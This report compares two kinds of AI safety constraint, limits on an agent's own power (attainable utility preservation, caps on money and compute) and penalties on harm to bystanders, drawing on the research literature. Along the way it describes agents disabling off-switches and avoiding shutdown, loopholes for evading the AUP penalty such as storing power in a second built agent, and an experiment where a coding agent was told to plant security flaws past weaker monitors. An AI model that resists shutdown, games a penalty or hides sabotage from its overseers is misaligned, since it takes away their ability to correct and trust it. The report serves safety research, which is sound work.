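# Limiting an AI's Own Power or Limiting Its Effects on Others: Two Safety Constraints Compared

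## Two ways to limit a powerful agent

An AI agent is a program that acts on its own to pursue a goal someone has set, such as booking rooms, running a warehouse, or writing and testing code. Two kinds of safety constraint address the power an agent might gain. An own-power limit restricts how much the agent may increase its ability to achieve goals. An effects constraint lets the agent increase that ability but penalizes it for reducing what people are able to do.

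One constraint can forbid conduct that the other permits. Suppose a company uses an agent for protein design, and over a few months the agent rents a large amount of computing power, builds up a cash reserve and collects login credentials for hundreds of systems. There was computing power to spare, and the agent has not used the credentials against anyone, so nobody is worse off. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that works for one manager and keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms and good time slots for her. The assistant need not gain any money, access or skill by doing so, yet her colleagues struggle to arrange their own work. The paper calls people in their position bystanders, meaning people an agent affects without serving them.

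An own-power limit would stop the protein agent early, perhaps long before anyone could tell whether its stockpile was dangerous, but would barely affect the scheduling assistant. An effects constraint would penalize the assistant for making rooms unavailable to others and leave the protein agent alone until somebody lost something. The two limits may overlap slightly, since a fine enough measure might count a reserved room as a tiny gain in the assistant's power. An assistant can cause this kind of harm without bad intent. Yang and colleagues trained assistants in gridworlds, which are simulated boards of squares, and rewarded them only for helping one user. A bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of the generated boards, depending on the conditions. Because these worlds are so simple, the results provide little evidence of how often this happens in real offices.

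Researchers have considered both ideas for a decade. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested penalizing an agent's influence, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of delicate electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. They also noted that side effects are a stand-in for harm to others, and that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

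### When the stated goal is wrong

Designers want constraints like these because they expect to get goals wrong. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that a very powerful agent could follow an instruction to filter spam by shutting down the internet. Makers of ordinary products worry about milder versions of this problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for model behaviour, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while controlling real-world side effects. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to models having harmful values, gaps in their knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions.

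One response is to patch the goal by adding penalties one at a time, first for breaking the vase, then for shorting the socket, then for damaging the wall. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every disruption in advance, and Armstrong and Levinstein add that the list must get longer as the agent becomes more powerful.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead treats goal-setting as a repeated game. The designers give the agent a goal, watch it go wrong, correct the goal and try again. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, they lose one round, but if it wrecks expensive machinery, they lose the later rounds too, because correcting the goal won't bring the machinery back. An agent that keeps many options open will often keep the right one open, even though nobody has told it which one that is.

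In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) state the hope behind this work, that getting an agent to change little should be easier than getting it to share the full range of human values. But defining impact still requires some of those values. Naiff and Goel describe an agent that measures its impact by the mass it displaces, and would therefore count the death of every human as a smaller impact than a slow drift in the planets' orbits. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes a related point, that a penalty on the size of an effect ignores whether the effect is good or bad, so a chemical process with toxic waste can receive no higher a penalty than one with harmless waste.

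Constraints on power avoid part of this problem by measuring abilities instead of physical changes. A locked door or a poisoned river changes what people can do next week, while a slight shift in a distant orbit does not. Someone must still decide which abilities count, but that is much less work than listing everything people care about.

Neither constraint addresses inner alignment, the problem that training can produce an agent that does not pursue the objective its designers wrote. Turner himself said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that limiting impact does not address it.

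### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most work on both constraints uses the language of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in a state, which includes everything about the world that matters for what happens next. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state (possibly with some randomness), and the agent receives a reward that represents how well it is doing by the designers' standards. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

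Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that lies k steps away by γ multiplied by itself k times. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. The value of an action, written Q, is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, write it in the standard way:

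$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action, π is the policy, r is the reward at each later step, and 𝔼 is the average over all possible random outcomes.

Attainable utility is the most reward an agent could expect for a given goal if it pursued that goal optimally from its present state. For example, an office robot might have the goal of putting flowers in a vase, with a single reward of 1 for success. If the reward is two steps away and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the robot's attainable utility for that goal is 0.81. If the robot breaks the vase by knocking it over, its attainable utility for that goal drops to zero, while its attainable utility for reaching the kitchen barely changes. An agent with high attainable utility for many goals is powerful, whether or not it ever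 pursues them.

Much of the disagreement over the two constraints is about whose abilities the designer should measure, since people have attainable utilities too. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures the agent's. Alamdari and colleagues objected in 2021 that several such methods account only for the agent's own future abilities, and proposed rewarding an agent partly for how well others can do after it has finished. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, raise the same objection to AUP and want the agent to increase human power directly.

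Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Turner that if a robot breaks his vase, the trouble is that he no longer has a vase, and what the robot can still do with vases hardly matters. Turner agreed that convenience explains much of the choice. A designer knows which actions a robot can take, but nobody has a good way to list the actions a human can take. He also offered a partial defence, which is that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing once corrected, there is a limit to how badly things can go for them. This seems right for a vase the robot could replace, but it is weaker for the scheduling assistant, which remains fully correctable even while the bystanders, who are not its users and may not know it exists, go without rooms.

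### Impact penalties and baselines

The simplest way to build either kind of constraint is with an impact penalty, which Armstrong and Levinstein write as U = u − μR. The agent maximizes U, where u measures success at the task, R measures the size of the agent's impact, and μ is a weight the designer picks. In AUP, R is the change in the agent's own attainable utilities, counting losses as well as gains, while in an effects constraint it is the loss in what other people can do.

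Any R needs a baseline, an account of what would have happened otherwise. The starting state of the world is a poor baseline, though an obvious one. Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent penalized for distance from it would resist every change, including changes that other people make. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports conveyor belt experiments in which agents interfered in this way.

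Designers can instead compare the actual world with one in which the agent never acted or, in Armstrong and Levinstein's version, one in which nobody managed to switch it on. The agent then no longer has a reason to prevent change, but it gains a reason to undo its own good work. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have been lost without the robot.

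Turner and colleagues therefore compare the agent's action at each step with doing nothing from that moment on. This fix works only if doing nothing is harmless, but Naiff and Goel observe that a self-driving car halfway round a bend will crash if it stops steering.

Constraints on effects have the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's loss against a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, so a different reference would give a different loss.

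### Penalties and hard caps

A penalty lets an agent accept more impact in exchange for better performance. Suppose one plan earns 5 points on the task and adds 1 unit to the agent's power, while a more ambitious plan earns 50 points and adds 20 units. With a penalty of 2 points per unit, the modest plan nets 3 points and the ambitious one nets 10, so the agent chooses the ambitious plan. A hard cap of 5 units rules that plan out however many points it earns. The designer could get the same result by raising the penalty to 3 points per unit, but would need to know roughly how much reward was available, and the next task may offer more. Armstrong and Levinstein saw this problem and recommended putting an upper bound on u, so that no success at the task could outweigh the penalty for a very large impact.

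Formally, a cap turns the problem into a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form, which is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected total cost at or below a stated threshold. A common way to solve it is to add a penalty whose weight rises during training while the agent exceeds the threshold and falls while the agent is below it. Because the threshold applies to an average, a few rare runs can still go far over it. A stricter cap applies at every step, but is harder to train with.

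Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are usually the wrong tool for a requirement that nobody may trade away. They give a small mathematical example in which no fixed weight produces the right answer. Below a certain weight, the solution exceeds the limit. Above it, the solution stays much further inside the limit than it needs to and performs far worse on the task as a result. Finding a workable weight also takes a lot of computation. In one image-classification problem, where the aim was to keep half of a neural network's parameters, the search took seven full rounds of training.

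Their remaining argument is about accountability, and it matters most for limits on power. Anyone can check a stated cap and see when it is relaxed, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. Turner made a similar point on AXRP when he imagined a knob for how much impact an agent may have, with competing firms each turning it up a little more. A cap would not remove that competitive pressure, but it would make each increase easier to see. Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that an agent that respects a limit in training may violate it on new data.

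### A parallel in competition law

Competition lawyers have long argued over a similar choice. When two large firms want to merge, a court can presume harm from market structure (the firms' market shares and the concentration of the market) and leave the firms to rebut the presumption. Or it can ask for evidence that the particular merger would have harmful effects, such as higher prices. An own-power limit resembles the structural presumption because it acts on size before anyone has shown harm, and an effects constraint resembles the case-by-case inquiry. This is only an analogy, because market share is measured against total sales, but an agent's power has no such natural denominator. Merging firms can also argue their case in court, while a penalty inside a reward function applies automatically. Competition law is useful here mainly as a long record of how each kind of rule goes wrong.

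### Robustness, measurability and gaming risk

This report compares the constraints on three criteria. The first is robustness, which is whether a constraint still holds when its assumptions fail. The car on the bend is a failure of robustness because the baseline assumed that inaction was safe. Another example, from Amodei and colleagues, is a cleaning robot that learned habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor.

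A constraint is measurable if someone can compute it from information they actually have. Limits on an agent's own power are initially easier to measure because the designer built the agent and can often inspect or simulate it. To score an effect on bystanders, Yang and colleagues had to simulate the bystanders too, using fixed rules of behaviour. Heitzig and Potham likewise assume a model of how people act given their goals.

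Gaming risk is the risk that an agent will satisfy a constraint as written while defeating its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot penalized for its influence over a vase can smash the vase now to remove the option of breaking it later. Making a constraint easier to measure can also make it easier to game. For example, a cap on the number of servers an agent rents is easy to check, but the agent can stay under it by paying someone else to run the computation.

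## Limiting the agent's own power

The case for limiting an agent's own power begins with Turner's proposal, in the blog post *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, that when an AI's goal differs from what people want, the best way to pursue that goal tends to be catastrophic, because power helps with almost any goal. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) borrows an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An agent whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture would do best by turning the whole planet into computers. It would do this without any hostility to people, because they are using resources that would raise its chance of finding a proof.

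If this is right, the main attraction of the approach is that an agent that gains nothing from power has no reason to take things away from people, and their options survive without anyone having to list or measure them. Turner measured the agent's abilities instead of people's partly for convenience. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced AUP, he reported that doing so also led to better behaviour.

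The conjecture allows exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing is harmless, though it isn't what people want, and a goal of hurting people is catastrophic whether or not power would help with it. In a discussion titled *Human values are complicated and fragile*, one reader worried that people would confuse a weak version of the conjecture with a strong one. The weak version is that if a goal without malice leads to catastrophe, power-seeking is the reason. The strong version is that misaligned goals usually do lead to catastrophe. An own-power limit needs only the weak version, since it works by preventing power-seeking, however rarely that would have led to catastrophe. Turner gave the conjecture a 70 percent chance of being true and, assuming it is, gave an 85 percent chance that the idea behind AUP, as distinct from any particular formula, would prevent catastrophe.

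### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a result that supports part of this picture. They measure the power an agent has in a state s by averaging its attainable utility there over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

V* is the attainable utility for a reward function R, and 𝔼 averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent receives it no matter what it does next. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

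The theorem compares actions that lead to separate parts of the world. An agent might have more options after turning right than after turning left, with everything it could do on the left having a counterpart on the right. If so, when any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, turning right is optimal at least as often as turning left. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so almost any other part of the world offers everything shutdown does and more.

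A small example shows where the result comes from. An agent will settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. The states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in some order, which makes 24 possible arrangements. Shutdown is worth 4 points in six of them, and the agent prefers to avoid it in the other 18, or three-quarters. With a hundred states, it would avoid shutdown in 99 percent of arrangements.

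The original theorem guaranteed only that at least half of the arrangements favour the larger set of options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, raised the guarantee to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in the first paper's toy environment. It also suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. Turner's thesis extends the results from optimal agents to many decision procedures whose targets a designer can change by adjusting a parameter.

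The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and it counts every shuffled reward function equally. It concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and this is the step that matters most for other people.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions that step by separating three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. A warning about AI catastrophe needs the third claim, which the theorem does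 not establish. For example, an agent that resists shutdown might otherwise be devoted to saving whales. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

Another objection is that the argument relies on counting states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that its states are all much the same. In the second case, the number of states is little help in predicting what the agent will do, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

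Thorstad also doubts that shuffled reward functions describe agents anyone is likely to build. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements of his values that favour crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit one. Training selects values, however imperfectly, and the theorem contains no model of training. Thorstad also complained in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that such arguments assume agents that are wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against it.

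This last complaint is the least convincing. Part of Thorstad's support for it is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence about how an agent will act after extensive training on a task. Turner points out in his thesis that an AI may know exactly what people want and still not do it.

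The other objections seriously weaken the claim that power-seeking is likely. They do less to weaken the case for limiting power, because a designer can reasonably guard against an unlikely catastrophe if the guard has few drawbacks. Dreamland also raises a measurement problem that Thorstad does not discuss. Under a penalty based on randomly chosen goals, entering Dreamland would count as a large gain in power, even though an agent there cannot affect anyone. This is because a larger set of reachable states usually contains something better for a random goal.

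### The penalty, revision by revision

The simplest version of AUP uses one auxiliary reward, meaning a reward function that has nothing to do with the task and serves only to measure the agent's abilities. It subtracts a penalty from the task reward R:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{Q^{*}_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)}\left|Q^{*}_{\text{aux}}(s,a)-Q^{*}_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

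Here a is the action the agent is considering, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Q* is the utility the agent can attain for the auxiliary goal after a or ∅, and the penalty applies whether a raises or lowers that utility relative to ∅. One natural auxiliary reward gives the agent a point for every step it remains switched on. Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown both help an agent stay on, so both incur a penalty.

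In 2020 Turner looked for ways a very capable agent could get around this formula, and revised it several times. He began with a loophole in the auxiliary reward. The agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and steps in whenever the agent tries to survive for longer than it originally could. The agent's measured ability to survive would then stay constant while it gained as much power as it liked for its real task.

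Turner fixed this by dropping the separate auxiliary reward and measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, R. An agent seeks power to do better at R, so it cannot get that benefit without raising the measure. The agent now maximizes R minus a penalty, which is a slightly different goal. Since subtracting a penalty can only lower the total, the agent's ability to achieve R is still an upper limit on its ability to achieve the penalized version.

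The remaining repairs are easier to follow with numbers. Take an agent that earns 1 point a step by processing orders, with a discount factor of 0.9. A point at every step from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Today only, the agent can spend its step renting extra servers. It would earn nothing now, but from the next step on it would earn 1.5 points a step, which is worth 15. So the three choices have these values:

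- processing orders: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10
- renting servers: 0 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.5
- doing nothing: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

With the agent's own reward in the formula, renting incurs a penalty of λ(13.5 − 9)/9, or 0.5λ. But processing orders also incurs a penalty, of λ(10 − 9)/9, or 0.11λ, merely because it earns a point. An agent should be able to do its job without being penalized, so Turner removed the immediate reward from the comparison and looked only at the agent's position afterwards. Processing orders and doing nothing both leave it with prospects worth 10, so ordinary work no longer incurs a penalty. Renting leaves it with prospects worth 15, so its penalty is λ(15 − 10)/9, or 0.56λ. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, pointed out that this change is safe only if grabbing the most reward available in a single step is safe.

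Next, Turner changed the scale. The formula so far divides by the value of doing nothing, which grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty shrinks when it matters most. An agent that already achieves 90 percent of what is possible may have to take power from people to reach 99 percent, even though the increase is small. Turner instead divided by the value the agent gives up by doing nothing rather than taking its best action. In the example, that is 13.5 − 9, or 4.5, so the penalty for renting becomes 5λ/4.5, or about 1.11λ.

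The change can alter the decision. With λ = 4, the penalty for renting is 2.2 points on the earlier scale, which leaves 11.3, still more than the 10 points from processing orders. On the new scale the penalty is 4.4 points, which leaves 9.1, so the agent keeps processing orders.

Finally, Turner stopped penalizing decreases. An agent that completes a one-off job can no longer collect the reward for completing it, so its attainable utility falls, and the earlier formulas charged it for finishing. The final penalty is

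$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s')\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s'')\right],\,0\right)}{V^{*}_{R}(s)-Q^{*}_{R}(s,\varnothing)}$$

where s′ is the state that follows the action and s″ is the state that follows doing nothing. If doing nothing is already the best choice, the denominator is zero and the agent simply does nothing.

Naiff and Goel put AUP in the same family as relative reachability, an older method that penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Both add up differences in what the agent can attain, but relative reachability counts only losses, while the original AUP counts losses and gains. Turner's final formula counts only gains. An agent that breaks a vase it has no use for gains no power, so the final formula does not penalize it. The original AUP was meant to prevent both side effects and power-seeking, but the final version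 largely gives up on preventing side effects in order to prevent power-seeking.

The final formula also has known flaws. An agent can get around it by holding power outside itself, for example in a second agent that it builds. This problem persisted through all of Turner's revisions, which he thought was evidence that it is hard to solve.

### From gridworlds to the Game of Life

Nearly all the experiments on AUP used the earlier formulas. The first set, which Turner describes in his thesis, used five small gridworlds, each with a different possible side effect. In the first three, an agent heading for a goal could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a person, or disable its off-switch. In the fourth, it could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, and in the fifth, it could block a pallet on its way to a human. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal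 or, in the fourth gridworld, for rescuing the vase. Causing the side effect subtracted 2 points, but this penalty was hidden from the agent. The auxiliary goals were 30 randomly chosen reward functions, and λ was 0.67.

An ordinary learning agent failed the first three levels. AUP passed all five when it could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Five random auxiliary goals were enough, although none contained information about crates or people. This supports Turner's hope that an agent that keeps many options open will often keep the right one open.

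Turner also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. A version that penalized only decreases in ability disabled the off-switch. Staying on leaves an agent more able to act than being off would, so the penalty did not apply. Penalizing only losses of ability therefore does not protect against an agent that resists correction, and this is the best experimental argument for penalizing gains as well.

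The simpler version of AUP, which learns from experience and does not plan, also failed the off-switch level. The switch would turn the agent off unless the agent disabled it within two steps. If the agent did nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so the formula assigned similar values to acting at once and doing nothing. With Turner's discount factor of 0.996 and a single auxiliary reward for staying on, those values are 250 and 249. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, but it would have been 250 if the formula had compared acting at once with actual shutdown.

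A heavier penalty protected the switch only by removing the agent's reason to finish the level. Reaching the goal ended the level, which eliminated all the agent's auxiliary abilities and incurred a penalty of λ, so finishing gave a net reward of 1 − λ. With λ at 1 or below, the agent disabled the switch and finished. Above 1, it left the switch alone, but it would not reach the goal in this level or the others. Turner's final formula does much better because it does not penalize finishing, and the agent disables the switch only when λ is 0.125 or less. But this was a quick check in one tiny world, and Turner left open whether the formula would produce mild behaviour in richer ones.

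The larger experiments instead measured side effects in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns, while the researchers separately measured how much it disturbed green cells unrelated to the task. The worlds have billions of possible states, and a careless move can set off changes that spread for a long time.

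Random goals are too hard to learn in worlds of this size, so the team let the agent wander for 100,000 steps, trained a small network to compress each view of the board into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, usually over 5 million training steps.

| Task | Disturbance of green cells, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
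|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy | 28% | Matched PPO, then passed it |
| Removing patterns, easy | About 75% | Competitive with PPO |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Below PPO |
| Building patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

These results are good for a method given no information about green cells, but they are uneven. On tasks where the board would stay still without the agent, penalizing any change from the starting position often protected the green cells better than AUP did, though it usually earned less reward. That simpler penalty failed when new cells appeared at random. The AUP agent stopped moving altogether once the researchers raised λ far enough.

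An agent in SafeLife cannot acquire power over anyone. The SafeLife experiments measure damage to things the agent ignores, and their penalty counts losses as well as gains, so they provide little evidence about the final formula, which does not count losses. Of these tests, only the off-switch level directly concerns power, and it has a few dozen states.

### Reward and what an agent wants

Turner later added a warning to his posts on AUP, in which he treated a reward function as the agent's goal. He now considers this a misconception. He thinks reward strengthens or weakens whatever processes inside the network produced the behaviour, and that the trained agent need not care about reward at all. He has also written that this mistake led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

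How reliably an agent follows the AUP penalty depends on whether it computes the penalty when choosing actions or was only trained on it. The planning agents in the gridworlds computed the penalty before each move, so their design ensured that they followed it. A network trained on the penalized reward may learn only the behaviors that kept the penalty low during training. Those behaviors may fail when the network finds a new way to gain power, and a more accurate formula would not fix this.

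One way around the difficulty is to apply the penalty from outside, when the agent is about to act. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does this with language models. The main model proposes several actions, a group of weaker models scores each one, and the system penalizes an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a safe default. The penalty has the same form as AUP's, but the scores replace attainable utilities, so the designers don't have to calculate what the agent could achieve. The system also raises λ after a bad outcome and lowers it after good ones.

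They compared this adjustable version with the original, fixed AUP in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both versions harmed animals on about 22 or 23 percent of steps, but the adjustable one earned 70 points and the fixed one 62. In a winter trial, the fixed version once stood still for 33 steps in a row, but it did less harm that winter, 19 against 55 for the adjustable version.

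The same paper includes a more realistic test on 300 software bugs. The researchers secretly told a coding agent to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough fixes. When the system always chose the thorough fix, it deployed a flawed one in 55 percent of cases and solved 29 percent of the bugs. When the target for flawed fixes was 5 percent, the system met it and solved 14.3 percent of the bugs. This is useful evidence that an AUP-style penalty can restrain a modern agent, although the system solved far fewer bugs. But the overseers scored how suspicious the code looked, and a fix can look suspicious without giving the agent any power.

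*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), another recent paper that builds on AUP, moves even further from limiting power. It keeps AUP's step-by-step comparison with doing nothing but penalizes only negative effects, the reverse of Turner's last revision. Neither project tests whether Turner's final formula would stop a capable agent from gaining power.

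### Hard caps on money, compute and permissions

A company that deploys an agent today can limit its power much more simply, by giving it a spending limit, a fixed amount of computing time and access to a short list of systems. A payment provider can refuse transactions above the spending limit regardless of what the agent learned in training or what its goals are. The limit holds as long as the agent cannot get around whoever enforces it.

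| Limit | What the designer needs to know | Useful work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on attainable utility | How well the agent could pursue its goal after each action, and after doing nothing | Investments that would make later work better or faster |
| Cap on money | What the agent spends, across all its accounts | Large purchases, however harmless |
| Cap on compute | How much machine time the agent uses, including rented time | Long or difficult tasks |
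| Limit on permissions | Which systems the job requires | Anything that needs access nobody foresaw |

A designer can find most of the information needed for a cap in bills and access logs. The penalty requires forecasts of everything the agent might achieve, and nobody can calculate these exactly for an agent working on the open internet. The agent could estimate them itself, but a designer who trusted it to do so honestly would have less need of the penalty.

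Caps cover only the resources someone thought to include. Turner objects in his thesis that listing every relevant constraint is hard for the same reason that specifying a complete reward function is hard. An agent on a tight budget can still gain influence by doing favours, learning people's secrets or writing better tools for itself. A good measure of attainable utility would register all of these, since each makes the agent better able to reach its goal. It would also register an attempt to avoid shutdown, even one that costs no money.

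That breadth means the penalty also blocks useful actions. In the worked example, it stopped the agent from renting servers to process orders faster, which most companies would have wanted. A high enough spending limit could have allowed the rental. Under the penalty, a helpful investment differs from a dangerous one only in size, so the penalty works only if dangerous plans gain much more power than useful ones do. Turner proposed starting with a very heavy penalty and slowly reducing it until the agent does something helpful. He argued that this avoids disaster if catastrophic plans incur, say, ten times the penalty of the most impactful plan a designer would reasonably want. The gap may be that large for a plan to take over the world, but this is less plausible for an agent that runs a business, where ordinary success means acquiring customers, money and staff.

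The first version of AUP combined the two kinds of limit. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner used a tiny reference action, making one paperclip, to set the unit of impact, and gave the agent a budget of these units. The agent's task reward had an upper bound, as Armstrong and Levinstein had recommended. In effect, the penalty capped the size of any single action, though the designer still had to calculate attainable utilities to enforce the cap.

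Overman and Bayati's experiment gives a rough idea of how much useful work a cap on compute can prevent. Their coding agent solved 12 percent of the bugs when it could take at most four turns, where a turn is one round of using its tools, and 29 percent when it could take between nine and twelve. A four-turn cap would therefore lose more than half of the useful work done under the higher limit. Even that limit is low, since model developers usually allow 25 to 100 turns or more on this benchmark, and report higher scores. The experiment cannot show how much safer the cap would make the agent, because the researchers told only the agent with the highest limit to plant flaws.

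## Protecting the options of other people

A spending limit would not stop the scheduling assistant from leaving its user's colleagues with nowhere to meet. An effects constraint targets that loss directly, but it requires the designer to express what other people can do as a number. Researchers first measured which states of the world an agent can still reach, and only later included other people in the formula.

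### Which states stay reachable

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which introduced relative reachability, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind start by defining how reachable a state y is from a state x:

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under policy π. States that take longer to reach score lower, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty compares the agent's present state s with a baseline state b:

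$$d(s;b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x}\max\left(R(b;x)-R(s;x),\,0\right)$$

Here |S| is the number of states, so d is the average loss of reachability. Making one state easier to reach cannot cancel a loss of reachability for another.

Averaging over states fixes a fault in a simpler penalty, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. The simpler penalty is at its maximum for any irreversible act, so it is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it sticks, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where it stays movable. Neither push lets the agent restore the starting position exactly, so the simpler penalty was the same for both and the agent took the shorter route. With relative reachability,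 it took the longer route because a box stuck in a corner makes far more states unreachable.

An action can also cause harm later, as when an agent sets a vase on a moving conveyor belt and the vase eventually falls off and breaks. To account for delayed harm, the method compares reachability at every step of two imagined futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting from its present state and the other from the baseline.

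Like AUP, relative reachability measures only what the agent itself can do. If a robot holds the only key to a storeroom, locking the door barely reduces the robot's own reachability, even though the residents can no longer get in. The formula also gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires the reachability of every state from every other state, which is impractical for anything much larger than a gridworld.

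### Rewards that include other people's prospects

Alamdari and colleagues put other people's prospects in place of the agent's own. In their basic setup, the agent does its task and stops, and then others act in the world it has left behind. On its last step the agent receives

$$r_{\text{value}}=\alpha_1\, r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

where r₁ is its ordinary task reward and s′ is the state in which it stops. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward that somebody could expect from that state onwards. The agent has a probability P for each V, so it need not know who will come next or what they will want. The weights α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward counts against everyone else's.

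A small amount of care can make a large difference. In one of their experiments, two agents work at the same time in a workshop with a single key, and each needs the key to build a box. (Here the first agent receives a share of the other's rewards as they come in.) With α₁ fixed at 1, the results depended on α₂ as follows:

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Other agent's reward |
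|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the other's by 90, so a weight of one-ninetieth is enough. Raising the weight above 1 only changes which agent waits.

These formulas reward an agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm, so they are more than constraints. Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that does not reward help. It replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent is penalised for lowering V below its starting value but not rewarded for raising it above that value. Even this version lets the agent harm someone and then make up for it by helping the same person.

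Who benefits depends on the formula. In another of their examples, several agents enter a room from different places and want to play with a doll. If the acting agent maximizes the average prospects of the others, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it maximizes the worst case, it moves the doll to suit whoever has farthest to walk. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one agent. All three are reasonable ways to be considerate, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one.

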